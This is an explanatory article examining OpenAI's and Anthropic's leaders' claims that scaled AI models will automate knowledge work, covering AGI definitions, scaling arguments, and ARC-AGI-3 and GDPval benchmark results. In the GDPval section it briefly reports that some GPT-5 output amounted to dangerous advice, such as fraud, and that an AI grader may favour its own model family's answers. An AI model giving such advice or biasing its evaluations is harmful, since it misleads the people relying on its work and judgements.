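# How OpenAI and Anthropic leaders argue that scaled AI models will automate knowledge work

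## What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by AI that can do human work

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then write, code and answer questions. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Their chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both argue that such models, trained with ever more computing power, data and practice tasks, will come to do most of the work that people now do at a computer. Both men run businesses that sell the technology they make these forecasts about. OpenAI has long used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined in 2018 by the economic value of the work a system can do. Amodei dislikes that term and instead writes of "powerful AI", which he describes by listing its abilities.

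### Knowledge work, agents, tasks and jobs

The claim is about knowledge work, meaning paid work that produces information, judgement or communication and that a person can mostly do at a computer. Accountancy and programming are clear examples, while nursing and roofing are not, even though nurses keep records and roofers write quotes.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software and other tools. A chatbot asked about overdue invoices will explain how to write a reminder, while an agent would open the accounts, find the unpaid invoices, and write and send the reminders. In January 2025, TIME reported Altman's prediction that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates ordinary programs through the screen, much as a person does. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026)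 reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

A job is a set of tasks, together with responsibility for how they turn out. An accountant reconciles bank statements, prepares tax returns, chases missing receipts, explains to a client why the bill went up, and answers for the result. If a model takes over the bank statements and the returns, the accountant's job changes but still exists.

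Automation means that AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. Often the same change is both, since automating an accountant's work on bank statements augments the accountant. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argued that while AI is better at only 90% of a job, people become far more productive at the other 10%, and that part grows until it employs almost everyone. He expects this to stop in the long run, once AI is effective and cheap enough at nearly everything. Until then, by his account, AI could automate a high share of tasks while very few people lose their jobs.

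### The Charter definition

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of that definition leaves something undecided.

The term "highly autonomous" sets no minimum time that a system must work alone and no limit on supervision. Human employees have managers and are still considered autonomous, so a system that works alone for a week but needs approval before it pays a supplier might count. A system that needs a new instruction every hour might also count if it is compared with a chatbot from 2018.

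"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average person, a trained professional or the best person in the field. It is also unclear whether performance includes speed and price as well as quality. If a model could write a market report in two minutes for a dollar, many employers would buy it even if it were slightly worse than an analyst's.

Whether an AI system can do "most" work can depend on whether work is measured in hours, wages, tasks or whole jobs. An economy might have six care workers who earn $30,000 a year and four analysts who earn $80,000, all working the same hours. A system that did all of the analysts' work and none of the care work would cover 40% of the hours but 64% of the wages. A system that instead did 60% of the tasks in every job would do most tasks but could not do any job in full.

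Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as building, cooking and lifting patients, but people who debate AGI often leave this out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the term AGI to AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months. TIME reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, included physical work when he cited the difficulty of robotics among his reasons for doubting confident claims that today's hardware is enough for AGI.

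The list of valuable work also changes. Togelius (2025) points out that nobody knows which tasks will matter economically in the future, because new tasks become important as technology takes over old ones. A carpenter in Roman Judea could not have known that the world would need software engineers, or that people could do that work. If the list is fixed as of 2018, a system might reach the target by mastering work that no longer pays much. If the list grows with the economy, the system must also be good at work nobody has invented yet, which no test can establish in advance. Only the fixed list can be measured, and OpenAI's later test of professional tasks, GDPval, is an attempt to measure part of it.

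### How OpenAI's wording moved

OpenAI has never withdrawn the Charter definition, but it has also used several looser ones. Business Insider quotes the company's stated goal as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. In July 2024 OpenAI shared a five-level scale with Bloomberg: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The newsletter enlightenedspectator notes that none of the five is labelled AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

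In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI, in which he calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and describes it as a "system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition is less demanding than the Charter's in nearly every respect. It replaces "outperform" with "at human level" and "most economically valuable work" with "many fields", and it no longer mentions autonomy. Altman's main example is a software agent with the skills of an engineer a few years into a career, which can do tasks of up to a couple of days but "will require lots of human supervision and direction". He asks the reader to imagine a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. In this example, the large economic effects come from systems that would individually struggle to meet the Charter's standard.

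Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI. He emphasizes that users should "reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks" with OpenAI's products. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the change as a move away from AGI as the ultimate goal and towards AI as a tool that is already altering work. That interpretation seems right. The change also suits OpenAI commercially, because its customers would rather buy help for their staff than hear about machines that outperform them.

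The term "AGI" also had legal consequences for several years, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, held rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. A popular chatbot could meet that test without automating anyone's job. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but The Decoder found no published criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. In April 2026, OpenAI announced an amended contract under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's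 technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison interprets those words as ending the AGI clause.

At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described AGI, now that no contract depends on it, as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to Franzen, the OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said at the same briefing that the company expects people to delegate more complex work "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". The Charter gives no way to tell whether a capable system working under human direction is "highly autonomous".

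Altman was more guarded when asked at a conference in November 2026 whether OpenAI's systems could already improve themselves. He answered that, as with AGI, it is hard to draw a clear line. A clip of his answer then spread as an announcement that AGI had arrived, but *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, explains that this took his words out of context.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

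Amodei's definition is longer and has not changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists six properties, and he expects a system with them to be similar in form to today's language models, though its architecture or training may differ.

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
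2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
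5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together on one, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular kinds of work.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The "country" comes from the last two properties, which concern quantity. Once a company has trained one such model, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle, which no employer can do with a good engineer. He took the speed range from the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He adds that the physical world and slow software would often limit such a system.

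Dario Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations and hype, and suggests "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another alternative. He also dislikes hearing company leaders talk about a post-AGI world as if they were prophets leading people to salvation. Windows Central reported that he called AGI a "marketing term" in a television interview. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, objects to the term for a different reason. She said in January 2026 that AI had already surpassed AGI by some definitions, with coding as her clearest example, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

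The definition of "powerful AI" also has weaknesses. "Most relevant fields" has the same problem with "most" as the Charter, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers dispute whether intelligence is one thing or a collection of separate abilities. The phrase "country of geniuses" carries some hype. But *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats all six properties essentially word for word, fifteen months after the first essay, so readers can hold Amodei to his definition more easily than they can hold OpenAI to its own.

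### An economic threshold and a list of abilities

The Charter sets an economic threshold, which a system meets by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, regardless of its internal workings, its speed or the number of copies. Amodei starts from what the system can do and infers the economic effects using further premises about cost, the physical world and how quickly institutions change. A critic can therefore accept his "country of geniuses" and still doubt his predictions about employment. The Charter's definition also leaves some room for doubt about employment, because a system could outperform people at most work without taking that work over, and firms might go on employing them.

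Amodei also sets a higher standard of skill than the one in OpenAI's Charter, because his system must exceed the most capable humans and the Charter's comparison is only with "humans". But he requires a narrower range of work, because he leaves out work that needs a body.

The first example is a system that does 90% of an accountant's tasks but needs a person to check every result. If those tasks fill 36 hours of a 40-hour week and checking takes a quarter as long as doing them, the accountant spends 9 hours checking and 4 on everything else, for a total of 13 hours instead of 40. If checking takes as long as doing the tasks, the system saves no time. The system might meet the "most" requirement in the Charter's definition, if that is counted by tasks within this one occupation, but it fails any strict reading of "highly autonomous". It also lacks Amodei's third property, because a smart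 employee asks questions but does not need someone to check every sum. It would meet Altman's February 2025 definition if it did as well in many other fields. If checking is quick, the system could change an accounting firm a great deal even though it fails both of the stricter definitions.

Amodei's definition is clearer than the Charter's about a system that does all computer work but no physical work. Such a system qualifies if it is skilled enough and if "computer work" includes operating robots and laboratory machines remotely. Under the Charter, the answer depends on how work is measured. In the economy of care workers and analysts above, the system would qualify by wages but not by hours. It would meet METR's definition, which sets physical work aside, if it could also manage projects that take months.

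The last system makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize but cannot learn a firm's routines, such as who approves expenses, which client wants the figures by phone, and why the March accounts always contain an odd adjustment. It probably fails the Charter test, because so much ordinary paid work depends on such knowledge. Amodei's fuller text suggests that it fails his test too, although his headline comparison with Nobel laureates suggests that it passes. He counts learning as part of intelligence, and a smart employee would pick up the routines in a few weeks. He also counts as learning what a model picks up, without retraining, from the material it is given during a task. A system that could do at least this might cope in a firm that writes down its routines and supplies them with every task, but it would keep making the same mistakes in a firm where nobody has written them down.

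## Why the leaders expect scaling to produce capable workers

Altman and Amodei both expect scaling to produce AI that can do knowledge work. Scaling means training models with more computing power, data and tasks, and giving them more computing power when they run. Altman's published argument is about what extra intelligence costs and what it is worth. Amodei extrapolates from about ten years of improving test results, and adds that AI now helps build its successors.

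### Altman's three observations

Altman builds *Three Observations* on these claims:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. As intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially.

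He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop in the near future.

The first claim rests on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers found that its prediction error falls smoothly as they add computing power and data, by about the same proportion for every tenfold increase. Altman extends this finding from prediction error to "intelligence", for which he gives no unit, so his version is better read as a rule of thumb.

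He gives one example for the second claim. OpenAI's price per token (a word or part of one) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That drop took some 16 months, so it works out to roughly 40-fold a year, well above his general rate. Moore's law, which he uses for comparison, is a doubling every 18 months, or only 1.6-fold a year. But the example covers just two products, both from OpenAI, and the price of a finished piece of work may not fall as much as the price per token, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens.

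The conclusion about investment depends on the third claim. If intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of resources, each further unit of intelligence requires ten times the resources of the one before. Whether the investment is worthwhile then depends on how fast value grows. The table gives three invented cases, with resources and value both starting at 1.

| Intelligence | Resources | Value if it doubles at each step | Value if it grows tenfold at each step | Value if the multiplier itself doubles (5, 10, 20, 40) |
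|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

If value doubles with each tenfold increase in resources, 10,000 times the resources produce 16 times the value, and the return on a dollar falls to less than a six-hundredth of what it was. The return stays constant if value grows tenfold at each step, and rises only if value grows faster than that. Ordinary exponential growth that multiplied value by 20 at each step would be enough. When growth is faster than exponential, the multiplier keeps rising. It will eventually pass ten if it rises without limit, but investors may get low returns until then. In the last column, the return halves and stays there for two steps before it recovers.

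So the first two claims could both be true and the conclusion still false. In the essay, Altman offers no evidence for the third claim, neither data on the value of earlier gains in intelligence nor an estimate of the multiplier.

Reliability is one reason to think he could be right over some range. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. A modest improvement can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one. After that, the value of this task levels off, and further growth has to come from longer or harder work. On a 200-step task, going from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the success rate from 13% to 82%. Nobody knows whether the economy has enough valuable long tasks to keep the multiplier above ten.

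The third claim is also about value to society, but investors need revenue, and the falling prices in the second claim limit what a company can charge. Amodei was more careful about revenue in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year after growing roughly tenfold annually. Amodei said that if he bought computing power for 2027 on the assumption that this growth would continue, and revenue reached $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, the company would go bankrupt. He is fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon it will bring in revenue, which is a reason to limit investment even if AI improves as fast as he expects.

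### The virtual co-worker

In his essay, Altman expects scaling to produce a million closely supervised software agents, and similar agents in every field of knowledge work. He grants that they will not have the biggest new ideas and will be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others".

Running more copies helps only as far as people can direct them. If each agent needs an hour of human attention a day, a million agents take up the full working day of 125,000 people. At five minutes a day, they need about 10,000 people. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so if one agent misreads a certain kind of contract, the others will probably misread it too.

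The extension from programming to every field is harder to justify. Automatic tests can show within seconds whether a program runs, so a model can practise programming millions of times with no person marking the results. No such test exists for a staff appraisal or a negotiating strategy. Altman doesn't argue for this step in the essay, but Amodei does, based on how training on many tasks carries over to new ones.

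### Amodei's extrapolation

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws. He describes these laws more broadly than Altman does, saying that models improve predictably at nearly every mental skill anyone can test as developers add computing power and training tasks. Public opinion swings between believing AI has hit a wall and getting excited about a breakthrough, he writes, but the underlying improvement stays smooth. Three years before the essay, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, some of the best engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI. If the trend continues, which he says is not certain, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

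The argument is weakest where it moves from every skill that people can measure to essentially everything. Skills with good tests tend to involve short tasks and clear answers, and much office work has neither. Where good tests exist, however, the trend held up well in 2026. Amodei wrote in January that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year OpenAI had a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

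Amodei thinks extrapolation probably underestimates the pace of progress, because AI writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next model. He wrote that a generation of AI able to build the next one by itself might be only one to two years away. But he told Patel that coding models had so far given a total speed-up of only perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If coding is half the work of building a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace. For the loop to accelerate as he expects, AI has to take over the rest of the research as well.

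Patel doubted even the smaller figures. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. He also asked why no company had turned a better coding model into a lasting lead. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that a lead was only starting to build. A 5% speed-up would be hard to see from outside, but Amodei's evidence for the larger figure is his own view of Anthropic.

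### What the companies are scaling

Amodei told Patel that he still held the theory of scaling he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argues that clever methods matter little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that training can keep pursuing at any size. The other factors he lists concern keeping the calculations numerically stable.

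Predicting text is one such goal. Another comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a general scaling law for this kind of training, though researchers had published one for text prediction. Amodei answered that other companies had reported scores in mathematics contests rising with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this across a wide variety of tasks. This is the same pattern as in Altman's first claim.

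Amodei argues from the history of language models that practice on some tasks will produce ability at others. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of internet text, did much better. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. He says the practice tasks are meant to produce general ability, and developers don't need to cover every skill.

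He is very confident about tasks whose results a computer or a person can verify, but slightly less confident about tasks that are harder to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says that models already apply much of what they learn from the first kind of task to the second, but that this transfer might never be complete. Many ordinary office tasks are also hard to verify, since a presentation to the board, for example, has no single correct answer to check it against.

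### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In a 2019 theory of intelligence, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, separately from its performance at any particular task. For example, two bookkeepers might get the same exam mark, one after a week's study and the other after ten years' practice. The mark does not show this difference, but it will matter when their employer changes its accounting system. Psychologists call the ability to work out unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence.

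The strongest objection to both leaders applies this distinction to AI. Models might learn thousands of skills in training and still be unable to learn the next one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and it gives them exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Human reasoning, the foundation says, does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Because gathering the knowledge and building the feedback are expensive, automation would spread field by field, starting where investors expect a return. Programming would be automated early, while the administration of an old pension scheme whose rules few people understand might not be automated for a long time, because nobody would pay to build the practice tasks.

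Patel raised a related objection, loosely based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, computing power and special practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei conceded that this was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He suggested that training does some of what evolution did for the human brain, while a trained model adapts quickly to the material a user gives it. That explains why training needs so much data, but not how well a model copes with work unlike anything in its training.

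### Learning on the job

Patel used the example of his own video editors, who learn over several months what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs to make. He had spent years building small AI tools for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rated the models' work at about seven out of ten. An editor who starts at that level improves with feedback, but Patel found no comparable way to help a model improve, so he kept hiring people.

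Amodei first replied that a model with good control of a computer could look through the old interviews, the audience's comments and the history of past edits, ask Patel and his staff questions, and use all of that to do the job. He added that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that the model is new to the company, because it can read the code. Patel answered that code is a special case, because a codebase is a written record of most of what a new programmer has to learn, and few other jobs have one.

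Amodei also answered that models may mostly not need to learn on the job. He argued that they already know more than any individual about most subjects, and that they learn within their context window, the material a model can take into account at once. He estimated that a million-token window holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks, and thought that broad knowledge and this short-term learning might together be enough for his "country of geniuses". He also saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, where a model keeps learning as it works.

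The gap is large in Patel's example. If a million tokens hold a week of an editor's experience, six months need about 26 million. Patel noted that windows had stayed at a similar size for about two years and that users reported worse results when they filled very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem, and it may be, but a longer window helps only with recorded information. Patel's editors learn partly from reactions that nobody writes down, so his objection seems right for jobs like theirs. Amodei's reply is convincing for programming and other work that leaves a full written record.

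### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test fluid intelligence directly. It consists of small computer games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to discover the rules, the goal and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the foundation keeps the games used for official scoring private. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve every one. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs on each level compared with people playing the game for the first time, so trying everything at random scores badly.

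*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test software caused part of the difficulty. OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

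The foundation now reports results from two setups. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
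| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from Faisal, who puts the standard score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 higher, at around 80%. The adapted score is more relevant to employers, who would run a model with whatever memory features work best. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that scaled models cannot master anything unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation's staff had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. They also saw Astra write each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and use them to plan, which looks much more like working out a problem than recalling an answer.

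Two doubts remain about how fluid this is. The score counts moves but not the computing used, and Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, while the human testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted. Developers might also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects something like this happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly when nobody had mentioned it. The private games make simple memorisation unlikely, but the models could still have practised heavily on games of the same general type.

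The results are weaker evidence about office work. The foundation designed each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so the test measures learning over a short session, while Patel's editors learn over months. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation itself says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

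An early report on its successor fits that expectation. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score at discovering a game's goal, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A player who guesses a game's goal correctly knows at once because they reach the next level, whereas a new editor who misjudges Patel's taste may not find out for weeks, if at all.

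## GDPval and what it shows about professional tasks

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that is much closer to an accountant's or an editor's daily work than games on a grid are. Models and professionals produce the same kinds of reports, spreadsheets and slides, and other professionals compare the results. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), and the test covers part of the "economically valuable work" mentioned in OpenAI's Charter.

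### How OpenAI built the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the paper selects the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, usually five of them. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks. The task lists came from O*NET, a US government database, and an OpenAI model classified each task as digital or not.

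The occupations listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and private detectives. The nurses' tasks, like all the others, are done mainly on a computer, and one of OpenAI's examples is a care plan.

Professionals with at least four years of experience, and an average of 14, wrote the tasks from their own past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. Half of the released tasks would take a professional five hours or less, and the longest would take 100 hours.

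In one open GDPval task, the audio technician of a touring band has to produce a one-page PDF of the stage, with icons for every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The brief, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, describes five musicians, their instruments and what each needs to hear on stage. The drummer, for example, needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position with both singers' voices in it. Like about a third of GDPval's tasks, this one has no reference files. Another task, shown on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster about *GDPval*, supplies two Word files. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a set of screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking members' accommodation.

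Experts from each task's occupation graded the open set. They saw the request, the files and unlabelled work from a model and from a professional, then ranked the two and explained their ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

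### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The original paper called this "just over half", but the revised *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) corrects it to "just under half".

GDPval also reports win rates for OpenAI's models, defined as the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. The rates were 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024), 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3, and 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025). The rate roughly tripled in a little over a year, and the paper describes the rise as approximately linear.

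Letting GPT-5 reason for longer added up to 6.1 percentage points, which also fits the leaders' account of scaling. But GPT-5 also gained 5 points from the combination of instructions to check its files before submitting them, better tools, and a step that picked the best of four attempts. The instructions also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Some of the gap between models and professionals therefore came from untidy files, which developers can fix more easily than poor judgement.

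Results varied a lot by type of work. Both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat the professionals at software development, according to the Transformer article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The graders explained in writing why models lost. The table adds up the revised paper's detailed categories as a share of all the work each model produced.

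| Reason for losing | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out or ignored something in the request | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Factual errors were the least common of the three faults. Some responses from Gemini and Grok contained a promise of a file but no file.

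OpenAI asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 18% of its work was unfit for use, including just under 2% that was dangerous or harmful, a rate that most firms would not tolerate in an employee.

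In 23% of these ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. Two experts grading the same work agreed only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts nearly as often, 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often when grading work by the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because it runs on GPT-5 and models tend to rate their own answers more highly.

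### Later scores and AI judges

By the time the team presented its 2026 poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the best model had reached a win-or-tie rate of roughly 74%. Several models were above 50%, meaning that graders judged their work on these tasks at least as good as an experienced professional's more than half the time.

The scores for the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 open tasks with web access and up to 250 turns. One of three AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' submissions without knowing which model made which. The results are converted into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time.

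In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1,830. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the order at the top means little. The ratings don't compare the models with people, because the scale is set by fixing a DeepSeek model at 1,600.

GPT-6 Astra did surprisingly badly for a model that had just mastered ARC-AGI-3. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. It may have put less work into each document, but Artificial Analysis did not test whether taking fewer turns lowered its score.

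The earlier version included a human baseline, which Artificial Analysis set at 1,000 points in June 2026. By September it had rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 on that scale. If the usual Elo formula holds across such a wide gap, the AI judges would prefer Fable's work to a professional's more than 99% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 74% that human experts gave the best model on the poster. Newer models are better, but AI judges may also favour the way AI models write and lay out documents. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that a model favours its own family, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all three share. The ratings are useful for ranking models against each other, but the 74% is better evidence of how models compare with people.

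### How much time a model saves

OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running time and the price of using it, and leave out human oversight. The paper includes that oversight by imagining a professional who gives the task to a model, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

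M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need alone. On the open set H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes in a working day of nearly seven hours.

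The first two rows below match the speed-ups in the paper. The other rows are illustrations that use GPT-5's running time but replace the paper's win rate with the later win-or-tie rate of 74%.

| Case | Model (minutes) | Review | Expected redoing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 12.5% good enough | 1.2 | 109 | 354 | 464 | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5, 39% good enough | 4.5 | 109 | 246 | 360 | 1.12 times |
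| Illustration: 74% good enough | 4.5 | 109 | 105 | 219 | 1.85 times |
| Illustration: always good enough | 4.5 | 109 | 0 | 114 | 3.56 times |
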